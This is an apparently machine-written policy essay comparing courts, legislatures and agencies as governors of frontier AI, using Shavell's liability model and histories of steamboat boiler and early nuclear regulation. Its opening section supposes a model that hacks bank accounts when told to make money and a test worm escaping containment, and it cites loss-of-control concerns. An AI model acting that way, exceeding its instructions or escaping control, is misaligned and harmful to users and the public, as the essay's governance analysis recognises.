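# Which institutions can govern frontier AI risks: courts, legislatures and expert agencies compared

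## Three institutions and four tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, whereas an older system might only read X-rays or play chess. A handful of companies build frontier models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The most capable models change quickly, so a law that fits them when it passes may fit their successors poorly two years later.

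Three kinds of public institution can set rules for these companies and enforce them. Courts decide lawsuits, mostly after somebody has suffered harm. Legislatures pass statutes, some of which create expert agencies. These specialised bodies can make rules, issue licences, inspect and order corrections. Governments already use all three together for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. How to divide the work for frontier AI is less settled. It depends on how well each institution performs a given task compared with the others, which legal scholars call its institutional competence.

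### The risks

Van der Merwe and colleagues give examples of both misuse and malfunction. In the misuse example, a company releases a system without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal has it write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In the malfunction example, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer wanted. They also describe a case in which the harm occurs before any release. Researchers testing a new model ask it for a sophisticated worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines.

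Loss of control is a more serious kind of malfunction. The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from general loss, in which no human can. Even a general loss might do little damage if the system's objectives matched the public's. Scherer doubts that this would be easy to ensure, because people cannot define their own values very precisely.

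Any of these events could also do more harm than a company can pay for. A developer can compensate the victims of a worm that ruins a few thousand computers, but a catastrophe that kills thousands of people may produce damages larger than the developer's entire worth. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous or indeterminate damages unfair. Other harms, such as interference in an election, injure nobody's body or property, so nobody has an ordinary claim to bring.

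Individual caution offers little protection against these risks. Scherer borrows the term "public risk" from the legal writer Peter Huber, who used it in 1985 for dangers that come from a central or mass-produced source, spread widely, and are mostly beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Huber's contemporaries were thinking of reactors and chemicals, but a person whose bank account is emptied by an AI model is in much the same position as someone downwind of a chemical plant.

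### How a court, a legislature and an agency act

A court can act only after somebody sues. Most suits over harm from AI fall under tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people sue those who harmed them. In the United States, the plaintiff begins by filing a complaint, which names the defendant and sets out what it did and why the law provides a remedy. The defendant usually then asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint would fail even if every allegation in it were true. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to produce documents and give testimony. An AI developer could have to hand over internal test results and the messages in which staff debated them.

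After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The remaining cases go to trial, usually before a jury, which answers narrow questions on a verdict form. A plaintiff who wins receives compensation and, in bad cases, punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Either side can then appeal. An appellate ruling binds lower courts in its own jurisdiction, but courts in other states can disagree. Few cases get this far, because the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment. A settlement pays the victim but gives later courts no ruling to follow.

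What the plaintiff must prove depends on the liability standard. Under negligence, the usual standard, a defendant is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even if it took all due care; courts reserve this standard for a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and rarely add to the list. Products liability, which covers harm from defective products, combines strict and negligence-like rules in a mix that differs by state. The other institutions' work can decide a negligence case, because courts treat violating a safety statute or departing from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

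Legislatures can act before harm occurs, which lawyers call *ex ante* action, as opposed to *ex post* damages or penalties. A member introduces a bill, a committee hears witnesses and amends the text, the chambers vote, and a president or governor signs or vetoes the result. The statute may set the rules itself, such as requiring developers to publish a safety plan, or it may state a goal and delegate the details to an agency, the courts or private organisations. Legislators who delegate can still exert control by setting the budget, summoning officials to hearings or taking the power back. Legislatures can also make tort law harsher or milder for a whole industry. Congress can also pass federal law that displaces state law, including state tort law, which is called preemption.

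An agency has only the powers that its founding statute gives it. To make a rule, a US federal agency prepares a regulatory analysis, obtains approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (the White House office that reviews draft rules) and invites public comment before it issues the final text. To get a licence, a company submits evidence that its product or plant is safe, and it may not proceed until the agency agrees. Inspectors then check whether the company complies with the rule or licence. If it does not, the agency can order a correction, impose a penalty or withdraw the licence, within the statute's limits, and the company can usually challenge the order in court. Agencies can also publish voluntary standards, or collect information about risks and make it public.

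### Judging institutions against each other

Each of these procedures has faults that can look fatal if a critic describes it alone. Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks taught American lawyers to consider the alternatives too. Their teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, circulated from the 1950s and appeared as a book in 1994. According to a summary in that edition, quoted by Scherer, each organ of government "has a special competence or expertise", so governing well means working out who should decide a matter as well as what the best policy is. Scholars in this tradition wrote mainly about courts and agencies. Scherer finds it odd that they largely neglected legislatures, given how much twentieth-century law came from statutes.

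Neil Komesar, a law professor at Wisconsin, made the comparison stricter in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He compares the market, the political process and the courts, all of them "massive, complex, and imperfect". Evidence that one works badly is therefore little reason to think another would do better. Showing that markets underprice pollution, for example, does not show that a legislature would do better, since the polluter may have more influence over the legislature than its neighbours do. Critics of courts who prefer agencies, or the reverse, need to make the same comparison.

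Komesar compares institutions by asking who takes part in them and how hard it is to take part. Shaffer (2013), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, lists the resulting biases: markets favour whoever has better information, politics favours organised groups, and litigation favours people with money because it is slow and expensive. Komesar also distinguishes minoritarian bias, in which a small, well-organised group gets its way against a large, scattered public, from majoritarian bias, in which the majority ignores harm to a few. Shaffer's example of majoritarian bias is the security policy that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which weighed most heavily on minorities. Frontier AI looks like a standard setting for minoritarian bias, because a handful of companies each have a great deal to lose from a strict rule, while each member of the public has only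 a small stake in it. Majoritarian bias is also possible if most people enjoy a product that badly hurts a few.

On this view, leaving safety to the developers is itself an institutional choice. A known weakness is that when one company cuts corners, its competitors face pressure to do the same.

Some critics find Komesar's method too narrow because it borrows economists' preoccupation with incentives, and others find it unwieldy because the number of relevant variables has no obvious limit. Shaffer takes the second complaint seriously, and argues that the framework is "empty" until somebody studies how real institutions behave in particular settings, and that case studies have no practical use without a framework to organise them. Historical cases can supply this evidence if we ask the same few questions about each one.

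### Four tests

The four tests for comparing the institutions are information, speed, participation and capture. They leave out a good deal, most obviously whether a rule struck the right balance between safety and the benefits of the technology. But a historian could judge, at least roughly, how an institution did on each test from the case files, the statute book and the agency's correspondence.

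The information test is whether the institution found out what was causing harm or was about to cause it, and who told it. Courts have the most powerful tool in discovery, but it works only on the case at hand. Scherer observes that judge and jury learn in detail about the feature that caused one injury but may never consider the technology's wider risks and benefits. Lawyers who want to win also choose the experts. A near miss, an event that did little or no harm but could have done far more, produces no plaintiff and so no discovery. Agencies can investigate on their own initiative, whereas judges must decide on the record that the parties build. Legislators depend on lobbyists and on hearings that only one committee's members attend.

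An agency's advantage in expertise shrinks when a technology is new, because the only people who understand it may be those building it, and they can earn far more in industry than a regulator pays. Lawsuits can also reduce how much is learned about the risks. A company that fears a negligence claim has a reason not to investigate or record its own model's dangers, since the records could later help a plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures correct this by requiring developers to document risks.

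The test of speed is how many years passed between the first serious accident or credible warning and a rule that bound the industry, and how long the institution then took to revise that rule as the technology changed. Scherer considers the common law especially unsuited to fast-changing industries, because it develops case by case and courts in different states may contradict each other for years. Van der Merwe and colleagues, by contrast, count adaptability among tort law's strengths, because a duty to take reasonable care applies to a new model on the day of its release, without any official having to update a rule. Both points hold, since the duty applies immediately but a ruling on what it requires may take years, even decades. In the meantime, a developer has to choose its precautions without that ruling. Agencies are not reliably quicker. By the time a proposed rule has passed through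 analysis, review and comment, the product it covers may have already caused harm or gone out of use.

Participation concerns who could start a proceeding, who could speak in it, and who bore the risk without being able to do either. Legislatures are formally the most open to participation, since voters choose their members and can approach them directly. In practice this access is weaker, because voters must choose a candidate for a whole bundle of views and candidates need money. After the 2012 elections, by Scherer's account, the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time party leaders expected them to give to hearings and votes or to meeting constituents. In court, a single injured person can force a large company to answer, which no other institution allows.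 But lawyers pick their cases for the likely payment, so people with small or scattered losses may find nobody to represent them. Agencies take comments from anyone but answer to voters only indirectly. A presidential committee complained in 1937 that the new federal agencies amounted to a "headless" fourth branch of government.

Capture is the bending of an institution's decisions toward the interests of the industry it governs. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because a regulator who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by the evidence. Stronger signs are that the institution decided in the industry's favour against what it knew, and that the industry drafted the decision, paid for it or supplied the people who made it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that courts may resist capture better than agencies do, since a company can lobby one central agency more easily than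 it can influence many judges in many states. They concede that industries have spent decades lobbying legislatures to restrict lawsuits, and that many of the field's leading technical researchers, who would be the natural expert witnesses, have close ties to the developers. Scherer declines to rank the institutions and says only that money buys influence in all three.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

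Economists have asked a narrower question about when the prospect of damages makes an industry safe and when direct regulation is needed. The standard answer comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

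If a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, that favours liability, which lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay for the harm that results. The next two considerations favour regulation. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do, which lawyers call "judgment-proof", is only partly deterred by the threat of damages. A company may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace, or is spread so thinly over so many people that none of them finds it worth suing. The costs of liability, according to Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), are lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the running of the courts. Regulation requires officials to check on companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence law is inherently cheaper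 to enforce because it examines conduct only after harm has occurred.

For frontier AI, some of these tests favor liability and others favor regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, and someone whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Liability's lower enforcement cost probably matters less than usual, because an agency would have only a few developers to watch.

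The mathematics is short. In the model that Shavell set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a firm spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, society is best off when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

The firm, however, pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and then pays no more than its assets y. Under liability it therefore minimises something smaller:

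x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

The two expressions lead to the same level of care only when a lawsuit is certain and the firm's assets cover the harm. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

Now take a single precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident from p1 to p2. Write H for the harm and A for the firm's assets, and suppose that suit is certain, so that q equals 1. Without the precaution the firm expects to pay p1 × min(H, A). With it, the firm expects to pay c + p2 × min(H, A). The firm takes the precaution when this second total is smaller, which means when

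(p1 − p2) × min(H, A) > c

Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and a $500 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion to society, or $1 billion, twice its cost. It is worth only 0.1% of $100 billion to the developer, or $100 million, so the developer skips it. A company would need more than $500 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. If victims had only an even chance of bringing a successful suit, the precaution's value to the $100 billion developer would drop to $50 million.

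The shortfall appears only when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. If the same accident threatened $50 billion of harm, the precaution would be worth $50 million to both society and the developer, and both would be right to reject it at a cost of $500 million. Once harm exceeds the developer's assets, further harm adds nothing to its financial incentive. A company with $100 billion has as much financial reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster as a $1 trillion one. Proposals to use punitive damages or compulsory insurance against such disasters respond to this shortfall.

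Shavell's formula simplifies by assuming that firms care only about expected cost. Managers who fear bankruptcy, prosecution or losing customers would spend more on safety than the formula predicts, and managers who underestimate the danger would spend less. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a version of this "winner's curse" in which the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. Shavell extends the model to cover such mistakes by supposing that the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms do not. A firm that underestimates the danger then takes even less care than its limited assets alone would suggest, and a regulatory standard can make up part of the difference.

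Regulation has its own flaw in the model. The regulator knows how much harm firms do on average but cannot tell which firm is the dangerous one, so it sets one standard for all. For example, if an accident would cost $20 billion at one developer and $180 billion at another, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 million at the first and $180 million at the second. A regulator who sees only the average of $100 billion will require any such precaution that costs up to $100 million. It will make the safer developer spend $60 million on a precaution worth $20 million, and let the riskier one skip a $150 million precaution worth $180 million.

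Since each method fails for a different reason, Shavell finds that using both is usually best, so that every firm must meet a minimum standard and also pay for the harm it causes. The regulator can then set the standard somewhat lower than it would if it worked alone, because the fear of damages leads the riskier firms to exceed it. If firms' assets or the chance of suit are low enough, however, no firm does more than the standard requires, and the regulator has to set it as if liability did not exist. The published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), keeps the conclusion that neither method is necessarily better than the other. For frontier AI, the model supports relying heavily on damages for harms that a developer could pay for and victims could trace, and almost entirely on binding rules for catastrophes.

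### Scherer's division of the work

Shavell assumes a regulator that already exists and has its powers. Scherer asks who should create it and what it should leave to others. In 2016, he found no earlier scholarship that had examined AI regulation in terms of institutional competence.

Scherer assigns the setting of goals to legislatures, which would decide how much public risk is acceptable and whether humans should ever hand over certain military or police decisions to machines. These are choices between values, and elected members have the best claim to make them. Agencies settle the substance of the rules, because their staff can work on one industry all year round while judges and legislators move from subject to subject. Courts decide individual cases. The rules of evidence make a trial very good for learning what happened in one case, though poor for learning what usually happens, and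 courts have long experience in dividing blame among the several companies behind one product. Scherer then designed a certification scheme around this division of work.

The agency is the weakest part, as Scherer partly acknowledges. A legislature can give a new agency almost any form, but that form is hard to change once the statute passes, because legislators who fear that the agency will expand beyond its mission write its leadership and procedures into law. AI research had changed direction repeatedly over six decades, so an agency that hired the experts of one period might struggle to judge the systems of the next.

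One of Scherer's premises is out of date. Twentieth-century hazards needed factories, reactors and large workforces, so regulators knew where to look. Scherer stressed that AI needed little visible infrastructure, since people could contribute to a project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. If a government's rules proved too intrusive, companies could cheaply move the work abroad. That described much of the field in 2016, but training a frontier model now takes data centres full of specialised chips, costs that few organisations can meet, and enough electricity to make the site hard to hide. Scherer had allowed for this, noting that large companies were already buying AI laboratories and would keep their lead if computing power turned out to be crucial, as it has.

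This change also affects which governments can regulate AI. Scherer wrote only about national legislatures, reasoning that a single state or province could regulate only a small fraction of such scattered research. Now that a handful of developers do the work, a state can regulate a large part of the frontier if several of them are based there or need its market. The work can still scatter after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy the model and alter it on much smaller machines in places an inspector wouldn't know to visit. And an agency that can locate a data centre still depends on the developer, or on its own testing, to learn what the model inside can do.

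## Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1873: from lawsuits to inspectors

A steamboat's boiler was a riveted iron cylinder in which a fire turned water into high-pressure steam. If the iron gave way, the steam could tear the boat apart and scald everyone nearby. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly explosion to 9 June 1816, aboard the *Washington*, a boat whose light engine and flat bottom suited the shallow rivers of the American interior. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) reports that within about fifteen years every town on the Mississippi relied on steamboats for trade.

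The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes that figure and adds newer data for the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries), where about 90 explosions killed about 940 people between 1825 and 1838.

Langlois and colleagues chose their title as a response to John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), a standard history of the subject. In Burke's account, the deaths gradually weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to protect the public, until scientists and an alarmed public pushed Congress to regulate. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was growing so fast that the risk per mile was falling well before any federal law, so the industry was never out of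 control. But passengers judged the danger by the disasters they heard about, and explosions on the western rivers killed 282 people in 1838 alone.

### Why so few victims sued

Injured passengers could sue for negligence, and the common law already held steamboat owners to a demanding standard of care, but few passengers sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the owners' poverty. Most boats belonged to partnerships or small groups of merchants and boatbuilders, and an explosion could destroy the most valuable thing they owned. These owners were judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, meaning that they could not pay in full for the harm they caused.

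The crew, who accounted for about a third of all the miles travelled in 1838, faced another obstacle. Under the fellow-servant rule, an employer was ordinarily not liable when one worker's carelessness injured another. The Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri was still applying this rule to boilers in 1872, saying in *Jones v. Yeager* that a fireman hurt solely through the engineer's neglect ordinarily had no claim against their employer.

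Plaintiffs also had to show what a careful owner would have done differently, and nobody really knew. Some engineers had apprenticed for only three months, and the popular theories about why boilers exploded were wrong.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

When a boiler explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology, its members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the proposal died. That year, craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute to promote the mechanical arts. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham paid the Institute to do it, and historians consider this the first federal grant for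 scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city. The team proved that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a common theory that blamed explosions on the hydrogen. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. Many people had believed that the injected water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so a normal pressure reading did not guarantee safety. The team's reports criticised the taps that engineers used to judge the water level and made recommendations on the quality of boiler iron.

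Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Engineers kept the fire going during a stop to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened metal that was no longer covered by water. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but Langlois and colleagues find that they didn't know why.

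The findings spread slowly. The Institute's journal published them in instalments, but the separate report had a print run of only 500, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new study with long extracts from the Institute's work. As late as 1860, Scientific American was considering whether a recent explosion fitted a theory that blamed sudden rises in pressure.

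### The 1838 Act

On 25 April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. White counts 81 dead, but Langlois and colleagues count 151. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster prompted the House to act. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation, became law on 7 July.

The Act made lawsuits easier to win. If a boiler burst and injured someone, the explosion counted as *prima facie* evidence of negligence, so the court presumed carelessness until the owner disproved it. As the court explained in *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co*, the injured person won if the evidence was evenly balanced. This was not strict liability, because an owner who proved due care still paid nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption in *New World v. King* and found that the owners' evidence had not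 rebutted it. Captains, engineers and pilots whose negligence killed someone also faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter.

But the presumption did nothing about owners who could not pay, and few people sued under it.

The inspections were weaker still. Owners had to have their boilers examined every six months by an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The owner paid five dollars for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Inspectors had to certify that a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the statute prescribed no test, and looking at a boiler revealed little about how much pressure it could bear. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent, according to Langlois and colleagues, who find no effect of the 1838 Act on explosions or deaths. The Act also required owners to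 employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but created no way to identify them.

### The 1852 Act

The U.S. Congress replaced this system on 30 August 1852 with a law that dealt with most of these faults. Its central requirement was an annual hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the highest allowed in service. A weak boiler would then fail during the inspection, with no steam in it. The law set the highest working pressure for a standard new high-pressure boiler at 110 pounds per square inch, which meant a test at 165, and inspectors rated other boilers by their strength against that standard.

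Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with the manufacturer's name and the quality of the metal. Boats needed a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, because crews sometimes weighted the valves down to get more speed. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors renewed yearly and could revoke.

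The President, with the Senate's advice, appointed nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam navigation. They oversaw local boards in 25 customs districts, each with one inspector for hulls and one for boilers. Owners still paid for inspections, but they now paid the customs collector, and the Treasury paid the inspectors a salary. An inspector who took any other fee lost the job and could go to prison. According to the abstract of *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), the two Acts established the first federal agency to regulate a private industry.

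The inspectors could also learn things that no lawsuit would have revealed. Licensed engineers had to point out defects and report any serious accident that put life in danger, including near misses, or lose their licences. Local boards could summon witnesses and question them under oath, and the supervising inspectors had to collect evidence on the causes of explosions for the Treasury to pass on to Congress.

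Collecting evidence did not always lead to good judgment. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents the history of the Evans safety guard, a device that automatically warned the engineer, as a failure of scientific technology within the inspection service.

Steamboat owners had considerable influence over the 1852 Act. East-coast owners mostly opposed legislation, but western owners wanted a different inspection system, paid for by the government. Owners also pushed for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to shift the cost of training onto others or to stop rivals from hiring unqualified men. They also say that owners got the presumption of negligence removed, but the Act does not mention the presumption and repeals only earlier provisions that were inconsistent with the new ones. The rules that owners helped to obtain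 included an independent test that their boilers could fail, so it is hard to call this capture.

Courts kept a role. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, an owner argued that complying with the two Acts was a complete defence. The court held that Congress had not taken away the common-law right to sue and that an inspector's certificate was only one piece of evidence. An owner who met the minimum set by the inspectors could therefore still be liable for negligence.

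### Deaths before and after

Multiplying the rates that Langlois and colleagues report by their traffic estimates gives approximate totals for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 (no federal law until the last months) | 90 | 940 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 (1838 Act) | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
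| 1853–1860 (1852 Act in force) | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The risk per mile fell by about two-thirds between the first two periods, while the law in force had no detectable effect. Several improvements had nothing to do with inspectors. Around 1850, wrought iron replaced the more brittle cast iron in the ends of boilers, and glass gauges made the water level easier to read. Owners also adopted the "doctor" pump, which ran independently of the paddle wheels and kept the boiler full at the dock. These changes must also account for some of the fall after 1852.

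Langlois and colleagues estimated the existing trend in explosions per mile and found that the rate dropped further once the 1852 Act took effect, to about 65% below what the trend alone predicted. They found no such drop when they repeated the test with 1848 or 1850 as the law's start date. They projected that the western rivers would have had about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the old trend had continued, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice as high by 1860, so the Act may have brought forward improvements that the industry would have made later anyway.

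The data cover only eight years under the new law, in which annual deaths ranged from 10 to 137, and they leave out snags, fires and collisions. They stop before April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded above Memphis with about 2,300 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers going home. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the deaths at more than 1,500, well over twice the total for 1853 to 1860. Still, the sharp improvement after 1852 is hard to explain without the inspections. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules did, but they did not test that idea. Of the law's provisions, they give the hydrostatic test the most credit.

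### Factory boilers and *Losee v. Buchanan*

The steamboat Acts did not apply to boilers on land, so neighbours of a factory had to rely on the courts. An early ruling in one New York case, the New York Supreme Court's *Losee v. Buchanan*, describes a very large rotary iron boiler that the Saratoga Paper Company used to boil straw at its mill in the village of Schuylerville. The boiler exploded and landed on the property of a neighbour, Harvey Losee, who sued the company, two of its directors and the boiler's makers.

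The jury found the company negligent but cleared the directors, Coe Buchanan and Daniel Bullard. Losee argued that they should pay regardless of fault, citing *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a recent English case about a reservoir that had flooded a mine. The English judges had held that anyone who keeps something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage, however careful they were. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's Commission of Appeals refused to follow them. Commissioner Earl wrote, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." He reasoned that a neighbour who suffered an unavoidable accident was compensated by the general good these things produced and by the right to build the same things on their own land.

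Earl's bargain is fair between neighbours who impose similar risks on each other, but much less fair between a paper mill and the people who live beside it. The trial judge had told the jurors that the defendants were not liable if the cause was a flaw in the metal that no known test could reveal, so the loss from such a flaw fell on the neighbour. Losee's claim against the boiler's makers failed too. The judge at the first trial dismissed it, although testimony described in the New York Court of Appeals' *Losee v. Clute* suggested that they had built the boiler badly, from poor iron, knowing that it would stand close to houses.

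### Insurers as inspectors

Some factory owners accepted inspection without a law requiring it. In Britain, the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association to promote boiler safety in manufacturing, according to Electric Scotland. Marten later argued for inspection in *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records*, presented to a meeting of engineers in Manchester in 1866. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in Connecticut that year, one year after the *Sultana* explosion, according to Design World.

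An insurer that pays for explosions has a direct interest in preventing them. It can examine a boiler before selling a policy, ask for repairs, and charge more or refuse cover if the owner won't make them. It also sees far more boilers than any one owner. Hartford published inspection statistics and accounts of explosions in its magazine, *The Locomotive*, which a reader in the online discussion *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852* remembers as full of research and technical advice. An insurer also has the money to pay victims, which is part of the case for compulsory insurance for AI developers.

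Voluntary insurance reaches only the owners who choose to buy it. According to an article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, those who most needed inspection opposed it most violently. The article reports 1,985 boiler explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896, against 157 in cities and towns, where the total steam power was greater. Farm and sawmill boilers may have differed in other ways, such as age or their operators' skill, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to inspection.

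### From the first deaths to a working rule

The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, twenty years after the *Washington* explosion, and Congress took another sixteen years to pass the 1852 Act. Ignorance explains much of the first delay but little of the second. From 1837 to 1852, boiler explosions killed nearly 2,000 people on the western rivers alone.

The time taken by the experiments doesn't fully explain why Congress waited until 1852 to require a water supply that worked at the dock. A bill that failed in 1832, while Bache's team was still at work, would have addressed the most common danger by forbidding crews to build up steam at a stop without an adequate supply of water. The 1838 Act required crews to open the safety valve at stops, which relieved the pressure but put no water in the boiler. By 1852, many owners had already fitted the pump that provided water at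 the dock.

The courts could apply the duty of care from the beginning, but they heard too few cases to turn it into instructions for building or running a boiler. In *Losee*, 57 years after the *Washington* explosion, the jury still had to decide whether lowering the pressure in a leaking boiler from 120 pounds to 110 was careful enough.

Congress moved fastest after a disaster. It passed the 1838 Act ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, but took another fourteen years to replace the weak inspections that Act had created. It wrote the 110-pound standard into the 1852 Act, so inspectors could not raise it as boilers improved. The 1852 Act also left out freight boats, ferries and tugs. Congress extended the requirements to steam vessels generally in 1871.

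## Nuclear power: a regulator that promoted its industry and a cap on liability

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that already ran the nuclear weapons programme, to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect the public from radiation. Unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1852, the AEC therefore had to promote the industry it regulated. In 1957, Congress also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

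According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), US officials hurried to develop nuclear power mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would do so first, even though forecasts from the early 1950s showed no immediate need for reactors. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Walker and Wellock worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory duties.

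### The Lagoona Beach permit

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it burns, at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, and engineers knew much less about breeders than about ordinary water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the commissioners privately that it did not have enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

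AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, while his staff were still reviewing the application. Another commissioner revealed the experts' doubts the next day. Michigan's governor asked to see the experts' report, and the AEC refused. On 2 August, the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit, which let construction start and left the safety questions for later. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

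The AEC had some defence. Its staff were more optimistic than the outside experts, the utilities had promised further tests, and the reactor could not run without a second licence. Even so, the agency overrode its own advisers and kept their advice from the state that would bear the risk. No company had to bribe or threaten anyone to capture the regulator, because Congress had already made the industry's growth one of the agency's goals.

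Trade unions challenged the permit. A federal appeals court set it aside, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1961, ruling that the AEC could postpone its final safety finding until the plant was ready to operate. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor, Fermi 1, and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radiation left the plant.

Congress responded sooner than the courts. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, considered splitting the agency in two, but advised against it because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, instead proposed to establish the expert panel by statute, publish its reports on licences and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three ideas, but accepted them because Anderson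 had attached them to the insurance bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted. The Joint Committee also favoured promotion, however. Many of its members thought the AEC was developing nuclear power too slowly, and in 1956 two of them introduced a bill to make the agency build six reactors itself.

### The emergency cooling tests

Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Many of the new reactors were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had operated one larger than about 200 megawatts.

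A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a small reactor, engineers trusted the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold the melted fuel and its radioactivity. An AEC task force concluded in October 1967 that containment might fail in a large one. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with water before it melted. Engineers had hardly tested this system. The AEC was planning a special reactor for such tests, but it took money from that project and other safety research to spend on breeder reactors.

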